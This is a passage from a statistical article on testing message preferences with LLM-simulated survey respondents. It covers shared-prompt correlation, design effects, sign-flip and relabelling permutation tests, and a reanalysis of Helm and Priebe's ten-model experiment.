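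Serial correlation causes less over-rejection than a shared prompt version. In a normal series where the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, each observation is appreciably correlated with only a few others. As the series grows, the variance of S approaches about 2.3 times N/4, and the size of the sign test settles near 20%. When every pair of respondents has a correlation of 0.5, the size is 71% at N = 50 and keeps rising with N. Falk and Kohne (1984), in *A Robustification of the Sign Test Under Mixing Conditions*, modified a two-sample sign test to tolerate dependence. However, "mixing" means that the dependence fades between distant observations, and it does not fade among simulated shoppers who read the same sentence.

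Event studies in finance are a closer parallel. They test whether some kind of news, such as a merger announcement, moves share prices. The analyst calculates each firm's abnormal return, the part of its price change that the general market doesn't explain, and tests whether the average is zero. If all the firms had their event on the same day, another shock that day may have moved many of their prices together, much as an appealing sentence moves many respondents. Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, found that even fairly low correlation then causes serious over-rejection. Pynnonen (2022), in *Non-Parametric Statistic for Testing Cumulative Abnormal Stock Returns*, cites 0.05 as an example of such a correlation. At that level, a t-test on 50 firms with equally correlated normal returns would reject a true null hypothesis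 about 30% of the time.

Pynnonen also shows that replacing returns with ranks does not remove the problem. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average rank by 1 + (n − 1)ρ̄, where n is the number of firms and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their ranks. Luoma, in *A Sign Test of Cumulative Abnormal Returns in Event Studies*, derives a similar result for signs. If correlations are confined to small groups, such as firms within an industry, the standardised sign statistic has a limiting variance of 1 + γ instead of 1, where γ is a constant that sums up the correlations (unrelated to the γ in Helm and Priebe's model). This constant stays finite because each firm is correlated with only a limited number of others. In a survey with shared prompt versions, the corresponding quantity is (N − 1)(2/π) arcsin r, which grows without limit as N increases.

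### The design effect

Survey statisticians use this arithmetic when they interview people in clusters, such as 25 residents in each of several villages. Neighbours resemble one another, so 25 neighbours provide less information than 25 people from all over the country. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance multiplies the variance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. For clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide the same information.

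The formula for Var(S) has this form. The correlation between two respondents' signs is (2/π) arcsin r, and all N respondents belong to a single cluster because they all read the same sentences. For r = 0.28, the correlation between signs is 0.18, the design effect for 50 respondents is 9.9, and the effective sample size is about 5. Adding respondents cannot raise the effective sample size above 1/0.18, or about 5.5. A researcher therefore learns no more about sneakers and boots in general from 10,000 simulated shoppers than from six independent ones.

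If r were known, the analyst could widen the cut-offs by the square root of the design effect. In a village survey, the analyst can estimate the correlation by comparing villages. In an event study, the analyst can observe how the same firms moved together on ordinary days, and Luoma uses 239 such days from before the event. The respondent-level differences allow no such comparison because they all contain the same shift. If every D_i rises by 0.1, the analyst can't tell whether the wording or a real preference caused it. The analyst loses the information needed to tell them apart when averaging each respondent's answers over the prompt versions. Before that step, the survey contains M separate draws of the shift, one for each version.

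## How does the sign-flip permutation test work?

Helm and Priebe pool all respondents and replicates for one prompt version at a time, instead of averaging over the versions first. This leaves one number per version, which keeps the M draws of the shared shift separate.

### One difference per prompt version

The version-level difference d_j is the share of "Yes" answers to version j of message A minus the share for version j of message B. In an invented survey with eight versions of each message, 50 respondents and 20 replicates, each share is calculated from 1,000 answers.

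| Version | "Yes" to A | "Yes" to B | d_j (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% | +10 |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | +4 |
| 3 | 51% | 53% | −2 |
| 4 | 51% | 44% | +7 |
| 5 | 59% | 47% | +12 |
| 6 | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| 7 | 46% | 49% | −3 |
| 8 | 55% | 49% | +6 |

The mean of the eight differences, T, is 4.875 points. Every respondent answered every version equally often, so the mean of the 50 respondent-level differences is also 4.875 points. Only the scatter around that mean differs between the two sets.

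Averaging over respondents shrinks nearly every source of variation except the shift they all share. With the earlier settings (ρ = 0.5, γ = 1, v = 4), 50 respondents and 20 replicates, the variance of d_j in logit units is 1.00 from the shared shift, 0.02 from individual shifts and 0.008 from the randomness of single answers. About 97% of the scatter among the d_j therefore comes from the shared shift, so the analyst can use it to see how far wording alone tends to move the result.

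Researchers in other fields change the unit for the same reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats all texts a language model generates from one prompt as a single unit because they are correlated. *Multi-level block permutation* describes the equivalent step in brain imaging, where analysts rearrange whole blocks of related observations instead of single ones.

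The choice of unit can change whether a difference is significant. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares sampling methods on the same questions and the same pools of candidate answers, once with one difference per question and once with one per pool. In one comparison, some differences were significant in the pool-level test but not in the question-level test. A significant pool-level result shows that the difference would recur with new pools for the same questions, while a significant question-level result shows that it holds across questions. A respondent-level test likewise shows only that a result would recur with new shoppers who read the same sentences.

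### Flipping the signs

If the two messages are equally attractive, chance decides which version in a pair comes out ahead, and each d_j could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test compares T with the means that such reversals produce:

1. Compute T, the mean of the d_j.
2. For each d_j, toss a fair coin to decide whether to reverse its sign.
3. Compute the mean of the resulting numbers.
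4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as T.

Eight versions allow only 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, so we can list them all instead of tossing coins. Ignoring signs, the eight differences sum to 49. Each minus sign lowers the sum by twice the number it is attached to, so the observed pattern, with minus signs on 2 and 3, sums to 49 − 2 × 5 = 39. A pattern favours A at least this strongly if the numbers with minus signs total 5 or less. Six patterns meet this condition: no minus signs, a minus sign on 2, 3, 4 or 5 alone, and the observed pattern itself. Reversing every sign in these six gives six more that favour B just as strongly, so p = 12/256 = 0.047.

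One of the six, with a minus sign on 5 alone, ties with the observed mean. Ties have to count, because counting only means strictly farther from zero than T would give 8 patterns and a p-value of 0.031, which is too low.

Suppose that 36 of the 50 respondents in this survey favoured sneakers. The respondent-level sign test gives a p-value of 0.003, which the researcher would probably treat as conclusive. The sign-flip test gives 0.047 for the same answers. If version 3 had favoured boots by four points instead of two, 18 of the 256 sign patterns would have been at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value would have been 0.07. Simulating more respondents would make the eight differences more precise, but the p-value could not fall below 2/256 because there would still be only eight differences.

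### Why the test is valid

The proof requires a null hypothesis under which each version's effect on the respondents is an independent draw from the same distribution, whether the version belongs to message A or message B.

Hold the respondents fixed, and put all their answers to version j of message A into one block and all their answers to version j of message B into another. Under the null hypothesis, the two blocks come from the same distribution, independently of each other and of all other blocks. Exchanging them therefore leaves the joint distribution of the whole data set unchanged. The exchange turns d_j into −d_j and does nothing to the other differences. The researcher can make this exchange in any selection of pairs, so for every choice of signs s_1, …, s_M, each +1 or −1,

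(d_1, …, d_M) has the same joint distribution as (s_1 d_1, …, s_M d_M).

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) calls this kind of condition the randomization hypothesis, meaning that a set of transformations leaves the distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis is true.

The argument holds however respondents' answers are related, whether they are independent or a single wording moves all 50 the same way, because correlated answers are in the same block and change sign together. Flipping the signs of individual respondents would break that correlation. If a wording has pushed all 50 shoppers towards A, reversing half of them produces a data set in which the same wording pushed 25 towards A and 25 away from it, which would almost never happen with a strong shared shift.

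This symmetry limits the size of the test to at most 5%. Given the absolute values of the d_j, all 2^M sign patterns are equally likely under the null hypothesis. The test rejects only if at most 5% of the patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, and no more than 5% of the patterns can meet that condition. In the example, the 12 most extreme patterns lead to rejection. The next four do not, because they tie at a mean of 4.625 points and would bring the share to 16/256, or 6.25%. Among surveys with these eight absolute values, the test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis in 12 of 256 cases, or 4.7%. The 5% limit holds for every set of absolute values, so it also holds overall.

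Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, stress that the rearrangements must form a mathematical group. The set must include the rearrangement that changes nothing and the reverse of every rearrangement in it, and applying any two in succession must give a rearrangement that is also in the set. The full set of sign patterns meets these conditions. The 70 patterns that flip exactly four of the eight differences do not, because flipping the same four differences twice changes nothing, and the pattern with no flips is not among the 70. A researcher might choose these patterns because a real preference then cancels out, but Hemerik and Goeman warn that tests based on a similar set, the balanced permutations, over-reject.

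Helm and Priebe's Theorem 2 states that the test is valid, but their proof relies on p_ij^A and p_ij^B being equal, which is not true of separately written versions. The ordinary sign test is also valid when they are equal, so the published proof covers only surveys that do not need the new test. The block argument covers the others, because it requires the two versions to come from the same distribution but not to have the same effect. A researcher who randomly splits 50 sneaker sentences into two halves guarantees that the versions come from the same distribution. A researcher comparing sneakers with boots has to assume it, and if the messages are equally attractive only on average, the differences may not be symmetric around zero.

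The theorem's statement that the size is exactly α for every level α and any number of versions is also too strong. With a single version, the only alternative to T is −T, which is equally far from zero, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never rejects. Hoeffding showed in 1952 that rejecting at random on the boundary, as in the randomised sign test, makes the size exact. In the eight-version example, 5% of 256 is 12.8 patterns, so the analyst would always reject for the 12 most extreme patterns and reject with probability 0.2 for each of the next four, which tie. Without this randomisation, the size is at most α, which is enough for most researchers.

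### Random flips and p-values of zero

Each additional version doubles the number of sign patterns. Twenty versions give 1,048,576 patterns, which an ordinary computer can still list quickly. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) lists all patterns for up to 20 paired differences and draws 100,000 at random for a set of 36. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that switches to random patterns when there are more than 12 differences.

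Helm and Priebe's algorithm draws random patterns regardless of the number of versions. If b of K random patterns give a mean at least as extreme as T, it returns b/K as the p-value. Suppose a survey has 25 versions and all of them favour A. Only 2 of the 33.5 million possible patterns are as extreme as the observed one, so 1,000 random draws will almost certainly include neither, and the algorithm will return a p-value of zero. Using the full list of patterns could never give zero, because the list always includes the observed pattern.

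Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend counting the observed arrangement along with the random ones:

p = (b + 1)/(K + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the observed pattern is a random draw from the possible patterns, as are the K others. It is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 draws, so the probability that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. Hemerik and Goeman give a full proof, which again depends on the group property.

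For a statistic without ties, Phipson and Smyth show that the uncorrected formula gives the test a size of (⌊Kα⌋ + 1)/(K + 1), where ⌊Kα⌋ is Kα rounded down. At the 5% level, this is 9.5% for 20 random draws and 5.1% for 1,000. The error hardly matters for a single test with many draws. For example, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* uses the uncorrected formula with 100,000 draws, and the error wouldn't change anyone's conclusion.

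It matters much more when a researcher runs many tests and applies a stricter level to each. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 p-values will be exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and they will stay significant under any correction for multiple testing. Studies of messages can also involve many tests because, as Helm and Priebe point out, the answers to message A can be reused in a comparison with message C. Ten messages form 45 pairs. Dividing the 5% level by 45 gives 0.11% per test, but with 1,000 random flips and uncorrected p-values, the actual rate is 0.20%, nearly twice that.

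Nadaf reports a p-value of 9.999 × 10⁻⁵, or 1/10,001, which is what the corrected formula gives if none of 10,000 random patterns is as extreme as the observed one. Nadaf describes this value as the test's resolution floor, not as an estimate.

Random flips can also make the test's result vary from run to run when the p-value is close to the significance level. If the analyst of the eight-version survey drew 1,000 random patterns instead of listing all 256, the corrected p-value would be 0.05 or less in only about two runs out of three. With so few versions, it is better to list every pattern and avoid this uncertainty.

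### When the pairing is arbitrary

In the table, version 1 of the sneaker message is next to version 1 of the boots message. If both messages use the same wording around the product, they belong together. If the two lists were written separately, as in Helm and Priebe's survey, the messages are next to each other only because of the order of the lists, and another order would be just as good.

The p-value depends on that order, even though T is 4.875 points in every case. Sorting both columns pairs the lowest percentage for A with the lowest for B, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The differences are then 4, 6, 5, 4, 3, 6, 5 and 6, all in favour of A, and the p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. Reversing one of the sorted columns pairs the lowest percentage for A with the highest for B. The differences are then −7, 0, 2, 2, 5, 9, 11 and 17, and the p-value is 32/256, or 0.125.

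There are 40,320 ways to pair eight versions with eight others. The test is valid for any pairing the researcher fixes without looking at the answers. But two researchers with identical data may reach opposite conclusions because they listed the versions in different orders, and a researcher who tries several orders can pick the p-value they prefer.

Relabelling ignores the pairing. The analyst pools the 16 version averages, divides them into eight "A" and eight "B" averages in every possible way, and computes the difference between the group means each time. Ritzwoller and colleagues recount Ronald Fisher's classic tea experiment, which worked like this. A colleague of Fisher's claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, so Fisher prepared four cups of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cups had the milk first, so the colleague had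 a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right by guessing.

Sixteen version averages can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. In 316 of them, the group means differ by at least 4.875 points in either direction, so the p-value is 316/12,870, or 0.025. The proof of validity still applies because, if all versions are drawn the same way, all 16 blocks of answers come from the same distribution, and the analyst can exchange any of them, not only the two in a pair.

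Relabelling matched versions makes the test less powerful because it ignores the pairing. Suppose the two shifts in each pair have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of their difference is then 0.4 times that of a single shift. Relabelling mixes versions from different pairs, so it compares T with a distribution that assumes about twice the variance of a single shift. That variance is five times too large, so a real preference would have to be about 2.2 times as strong to reach significance. Researchers should therefore flip pairs when the versions are matched and relabel all versions when they are not. In the Python library SciPy, the permutation test's "samples" setting flips pairs and its "independent" setting relabels versions.

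### If one message's versions vary more

Boots sentences might vary more in appeal than sneaker sentences even if the two messages are equally attractive on average. The two versions would then come from different distributions, with the same mean but different spreads.

Flipping pairs can work even when the two messages' averages have different spreads. If the averages for each message are distributed symmetrically around the common mean, their differences are symmetric around zero. In *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain that for brain-imaging data, sign flips require independent errors with symmetric distributions but allow unequal variances, whereas ordinary permutation allows asymmetry but requires equal variances.

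Relabelling is exact only if the two distributions are identical. For a difference in means, Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, show that its size still approaches the level in large samples if the two groups are equally large or have equal variances. If neither condition holds, the size can be far too high or too low. With m versions of A and n versions of B, whose averages have variances σ_A² and σ_B², the difference in means has variance

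σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n.

Relabelling mixes the two groups, and in large samples the variance it produces is

σ_A²/n + σ_B²/m,

with the group sizes the wrong way round. Take Helm and Priebe's 50 sneaker sentences and 25 boots sentences. If the boots averages had twice the standard deviation of the sneaker averages, the true variance would be 1.5 times the one from relabelling, and the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time. If the sneaker averages were the more variable ones, it would reject less than 2% of the time and would miss many real preferences.

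Chung and Romano solve this by dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard error, √(s_A²/m + s_B²/n), where s_A² and s_B² are the sample variances, and recomputing this ratio for every relabelling. The test remains exact when the two distributions are identical and becomes correct in large samples when they differ. It can also use all 75 sentences, while flipping pairs would discard half of the sneaker list. When both groups have the same number of versions, the division does not change the p-value. The total variation among the averages is fixed, so a split with a larger difference between the groups has less variation within them, and the difference and the ratio rank the splits in the same order.

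A small error can remain even with equal group sizes. If there are eight versions of each message and those of one message do not vary at all, relabelling rejects a true null hypothesis about 7% of the time, assuming the other averages are normally distributed. Proschan (2004), in *A Permutation Approach to the Behrens-Fisher Problem*, offers a more cautious test that averages over all possible pairings instead of choosing one. For equal group sizes, its parametric form is the ordinary unpaired t-test with half the usual degrees of freedom, which raises the t needed for significance. In the eight-version survey, t is 2.62, which gives a p-value of 0.020 with the usual 14 degrees of freedom and 0.034 with 7. The method is conservative when the two spreads are similar and becomes less so as they differ more.

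## What happened when the tests were run on ten language models?

Helm and Priebe ran the sign test and the sign-flip test on answers from ten language models. They set up the comparison so that every rejection would be a false positive.

### The survey

Four of the models come from the French company Mistral and six from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The Qwen3 models have between 0.6 and 32 billion (B) parameters. Three of the Mistral models, called Ministral, have 3, 8 and 14 billion, while Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion but uses only 41 billion at a time. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, December 2025) announced all four Mistral models.

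An eleventh model, Mistral Small, wrote the 100 shopper descriptions, 50 sneaker sentences and 25 boots sentences. Each of the ten models then played every shopper and answered "Yes" or "No" to each sentence 20 times. For example, a model played a widowed 60-year-old retired teacher on a low income and responded to "I'm on the hunt for boots to buy". This took 150,000 requests per model, or 1.5 million in total. Helm and Priebe limited every answer to one token (a word or part of a word) and turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning before answering.

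The null comparison used the two halves of the sneaker list as messages A and B. For each combination of the numbers of respondents, versions and replicates, 200 smaller surveys were drawn at random from the stored answers, and both tests were applied to each survey at the 5% level. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis with five versions per message and five replicates.

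| Model | Average "Yes" rate | Sign test, N = 10 | Sign test, N = 50 | Sign-flip test, N = 10 | Sign-flip test, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 45% | 18% | 54% | 5% | 6% |
| Ministral 8B | 67% | 27% | 65% | 1% | 2% |
| Ministral 14B | 38% | 20% | 59% | 4% | 7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7% | 2% | 44% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 1% | 59% | 3% | 5% |
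| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 0% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 28% | 71% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 32% | 68% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 21% | 56% | 2% | 4% |

Qwen3-0.6B answered "Yes" to everything, so all its differences were zero and neither test could reject. For the other nine models, the sign test rejected in 0% to 32% of surveys with 10 respondents and in 31% to 72% of surveys with 50, across all the settings Helm and Priebe tried. The highest rates are close to the 36% and 71% expected in theory when two respondents' differences have a correlation of one half.

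### Versions and replicates

Helm and Priebe's rates hardly support their claim that the sign test's over-rejection grows with the number of versions. With 50 respondents and five replicates, the average rate over the nine models was 57% with both five and ten versions. The rate went up in four models, went down in three and stayed the same in two. The formula for r also implies no growth, since M cancels out of it.

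The number of replicates did have an effect. When Helm and Priebe kept five versions and doubled the replicates from five to ten, the rate rose in eight of the nine models and stayed the same in the ninth. The average rose only from 57% to 60%. With 200 surveys, a single rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so one model's increase is weak evidence on its own, but eight increases and no decreases are harder to attribute to chance.

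### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test rejected in 1% to 8% of surveys, with an average of about 4%. A rate of 5% estimated from 200 surveys has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so rates between 2% and 8% are compatible with a true rate of 5%. Only two of the 54 rates reach 8%, no more than chance would produce, but both belong to Ministral 8B with ten versions. If Helm and Priebe split the sentences only once, that model may have slightly favored one half, and a valid test would sometimes detect this.

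The permutation test's low rejection rates were expected, because random halves of a single list meet the test's condition by design. This part of the experiment therefore mostly checks the software, though the rates are still puzzling, since an exact sign-flip test with five versions could not reject at the 5% level at all. The sign test's rates are more informative, because no one could have worked out from mathematics alone how much real models share their reactions to wording, and therefore whether the error would be 6% or 60%.

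### Models that nearly always give the same answer

With 10 respondents, the sign test looks safe for Mistral Large 3, which seldom answers "Yes", and for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which seldom answer "No". With 50 respondents, it rejects in 35% to 59% of surveys for the same three models.

This happens because respondents who nearly always give the same answer often tie, and the sign test drops ties. Suppose 60% of respondents tie. In a survey of 10, about four remain, and the test cannot reject with fewer than six. If respondents tie independently of one another, fewer than six remain in five out of six such surveys. In a survey of 50, about 20 remain, and the test rejects if at least 15 of them agree.

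Simulated respondents who are not tied will often agree on which message they favour. When "No" is rare, most of the "No" answers may come from a few unappealing sentences. If one of these sentences is in message A, nearly all the respondents who are not tied will favour B.

Helm and Priebe mention only Mistral Large 3 as an exception, which they attribute to the lack of variation in its answers. The two small Qwen3 models show the same pattern even more clearly. In a pilot survey of 10 shoppers simulated by Qwen3-1.7B, the sign test would give a false positive about once in a hundred surveys, but in the full survey of 50 it would give one more than half the time.

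### Estimating the shared shift

Helm and Priebe estimated ρ and γ for each model from the sneaker answers, in four steps:

1. For each respondent, compute the share of "Yes" over all 50 sentences and 20 replicates, and take its logit.
2. For each respondent and sentence, take the logit of the share of "Yes" among the 20 replicates and subtract the respondent's logit from step 1. The result, e_ij, shows how far sentence j moved respondent i.
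3. Compute the variance of all the e_ij. This is the total variance, and its reciprocal is the estimate of γ.
4. Average the e_ij for each sentence over the N respondents and compute the variance V of these averages. The shared variance is (N × V − total variance)/(N − 1), and dividing it by the total variance gives the estimate of ρ.

The subtraction in step 4 is needed because individual shifts do not average out completely. With 100 respondents it makes little difference. If the total variance is 1.00 and V is 0.485, the shared variance is (48.5 − 1)/99 = 0.48.

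The next table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is 1/√γ, the standard deviation of a sentence's effect on a respondent.

| Model | ρ | γ | Effect of wording (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.48 (0.06) | 1.01 (0.16) | 1.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.36 (0.05) | 1.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.45 (0.05) | 0.40 (0.05) | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.16 (0.05) | 1.06 (0.37) | 1.0 |
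| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 (0.04) | 1.34 (0.50) | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 (0.03) | 1.10 (0.47) | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.03) | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.02) | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.31 (0.05) | 0.49 (0.06) | 1.4 |

Helm and Priebe computed the standard errors with a bootstrap, redrawing the respondents and the sentences at random 1,000 times and repeating the estimation each time. The resulting confidence intervals for ρ exclude zero in all nine models.

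These estimates of ρ are probably too low, because the randomness of single answers adds to the total variance. Each share is based on only 20 answers, which adds about v/20 = 4/20 = 0.2 to the variance of each e_ij for a respondent who says "Yes" half the time. Averaging over 100 respondents removes nearly all of this noise from the shared variance, but it stays in the total variance. The procedure therefore estimates roughly ρ/(1 + γv/20), which is the earlier formula for r with 20 replicates. For Ministral 3B the total variance is 0.99, and subtracting 0.2 raises the estimate of ρ from 0.48 to about 0.60.

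The corrected figures can be used to check the theory against the measured rates. For Ministral 3B, they imply a correlation r of 0.30 with five replicates and 0.40 with ten.

| Ministral 3B | Predicted, N = 10 | Measured, N = 10 | Predicted, N = 50 | Measured, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 versions, 5 replicates | 21% | 18% | 57% | 54% |
| 10 versions, 5 replicates | 21% | 21% | 57% | 56% |
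| 5 versions, 10 replicates | 28% | 26% | 65% | 62% |

Some of this agreement must be luck, since the calculation assumes every shopper says "Yes" about half the time, while Ministral 3B's shoppers ranged from near 0% to near 100%. The prediction is less accurate for Qwen3-14B. With 50 respondents and five replicates, the predicted rejection rate is 63%, but the sign test rejected in 68% of surveys with five versions and 71% with ten. Wording shifts that model's answers by 2.5 logits, which is too much for a linear approximation.

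The estimates are least reliable for models that nearly always give the same answer. If all 20 replicates agree, the logit is infinite. Helm and Priebe presumably left such cases out, since they calculate the variance only over "valid" combinations of respondent and sentence. For a respondent with a 97% chance of saying "Yes", more than half of the combinations would drop out. The rest all contain at least one "No", which makes the sentences look more alike than they are. At Qwen3-1.7B's estimated correlation of 0.20, at most 47% of surveys with 50 respondents would produce a false rejection, even if no respondents tied. The measured rate was 59%, so the true correlation is probably higher.

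### How far the results carry over

All 200 surveys in a setting draw on the same 100 shoppers and the same 50 sentences, so the standard error of 1.5 points describes only how precisely the surveys measure the rate for that pool. A different list of sentences could have given a different rate, and drawing more surveys from the same list would not show how large the difference might be.

Researchers could disagree about whether the 50 sneaker sentences are equivalent. Of these, 27 say "sneakers", 11 say "trainers", 11 mention athletic shoes or footwear in some form, and one asks for running shoes. A shopper could reasonably want sneakers but not running shoes, so some of the shared shift may be a sensible response to a different product. A researcher with a stricter definition of equivalence would find a smaller ρ. All 25 boots sentences say "boots", so the estimates from sneakers may also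 overstate how much the boots wordings vary.

The experiment also covers only one question, asked through one template about one kind of purchase. Nine of the ten models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and all ten had to answer in a single token without reasoning first. Respondents share a reaction to wording in every model that varies its answers at all, so that finding is solid for these models, but the values of ρ can't be assumed to hold for a survey about insurance or politics.

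### Models that prefer different products

When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, the preferred product depended on the model. Ministral 8B favoured sneakers, while Qwen3-8B, the same size, favoured boots. Size did not predict the strength of the preference either. In both families, the estimated effect peaked at 14 billion parameters and was much smaller in the largest model.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. Qwen3-8B has a shared variance of about 0.39/0.20 = 1.95. If the boots sentences vary as much as the sneaker sentences, the standard error of the estimated preference is √(1.95/50 + 1.95/25), or 0.34 logits, even with all 75 sentences. The estimate would then have to exceed about 0.67 logits to be significant, which is enough to move a respondent's probability from 50% to 66%. In Helm and Priebe's trials, the sign-flip test detected a preference in Qwen3-8B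 in at most 20% of surveys, compared with up to 67% for Ministral 8B, so Qwen3-8B may have no preference.

Other studies give stronger reason to expect models to disagree. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine Llama, Qwen and Mistral models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. The two largest Llama models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the travellers.

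Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. They measure the gap between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes and 0.13 to 0.33 between different prompts. But most of those prompts changed the traveller's age, education or departure airport, not just the wording. When they compared the Llama models on a single departure airport, as they did for Qwen and Mistral, the divergence between sizes fell to between 0.17 and 0.33, about the same as between prompts.

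The choice of model is one of several decisions that researchers could reasonably make differently. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) repeated a published simulation with 66 alternative configurations. The correlation between the simulated and the human pattern of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Newer models

No independent replication of Helm and Priebe's experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An exact replication is becoming less convenient because Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) now marks the largest of the ten models as deprecated and directs users to Mistral Large 4. A laboratory with enough hardware can still run the older model, though, because its weights are public.

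Two studies from late 2026 examined whether newer models also react to harmless rewording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of simulated players chose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when a plain text described its character and 23% when a more descriptive text described the same character. The largest gap between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Much of GPT-5.2's gap arose because the players reacted to each other. Its gap averaged 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, which is the better comparison for shoppers who never interact.

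In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 classic social experiments with eight models. They scored each model by how often its effects went in the same direction as in the human study, minus how often they went the opposite way. GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 0.45. Its score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 across five paraphrases of the role instruction that all simulated participants share. This is only weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because picking out the best and worst of five exaggerates the contrast and, judging by the published confidence intervals, neither score would differ significantly from 0.45 after correcting for five comparisons. Doubling the number of participants made no significant difference.

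Both studies reworded text that a message test would keep the same for messages A and B. Much of the resulting shift would therefore cancel when the analyst subtracts one message's result from the other's. But the cooperation experiment shows that newer models' answers can still shift together when a prompt changes. Nobody has yet measured how much of that shift would remain in a comparison of sneakers with boots on models of this generation.

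## How many prompt versions are needed?

A test that treats each prompt version as one observation has only as many observations as there are versions, however many simulated respondents share each one. Having few versions therefore limits how small the p-value can be and reduces the test's power to detect a real preference.

### The smallest possible p-value

The sign-flip test gives its smallest p-value when all M version-level differences favour the same message. Only the observed sign pattern and its mirror image are then that extreme, so the p-value is 2/2^M. With five versions this is 0.0625, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level even if every respondent strongly prefers sneakers. Rejecting at that level requires at least six versions.

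Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, give the same minimum for data that fall into a few clusters, such as villages. They estimate an effect separately in each cluster and flip the signs of the estimates. They also derive a confidence interval containing every effect size the test would not reject. With five clusters, the 95% interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

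Relabelling, the better choice for unmatched versions, needs only four versions per message. The eight versions can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. As Phipson and Smyth point out, swapping two groups of equal size leaves a two-sided statistic unchanged. At least two splits therefore tie for the most extreme result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

The table shows the smallest p-value and the size of each test at the 5% level, assuming that only mirror-image patterns tie.

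| Versions per message | Sign flips: smallest p | Sign flips: size | Relabelling: smallest p | Relabelling: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0% | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0% | 0.008 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 3.1% | 0.002 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 0.0002 | 5.0% |

Six matched versions are a bare minimum, because the test then rejects only if all six differences have the same sign. If each difference has an 80% chance of favouring sneakers, all six do so in only 26% of surveys. Comparing ten messages at a stricter significance level of 0.11% per pair requires at least 11 versions for sign flips or seven for relabelling.

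### Rejections that five versions cannot produce

The coarse p-values also mean that the test does not have exact size for every number of versions, contrary to Helm and Priebe's claim. Hemerik and Goeman prove that, without ties, a permutation test whose decision is not randomized has size α only if α is a multiple of 1/m, where m is the number of distinct values the statistic can take. Five sign flips give 16 distinct values, so the size must be a multiple of 6.25%.

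Yet Helm and Priebe report many rejections with five versions. When both messages offered sneakers, their test rejected in an average of 4.7% of surveys with 50 respondents, excluding the model that always said "Yes". When they compared sneakers with boots, it rejected in up to 67% of surveys. A test that listed all 32 sign patterns would not have rejected in any of them.

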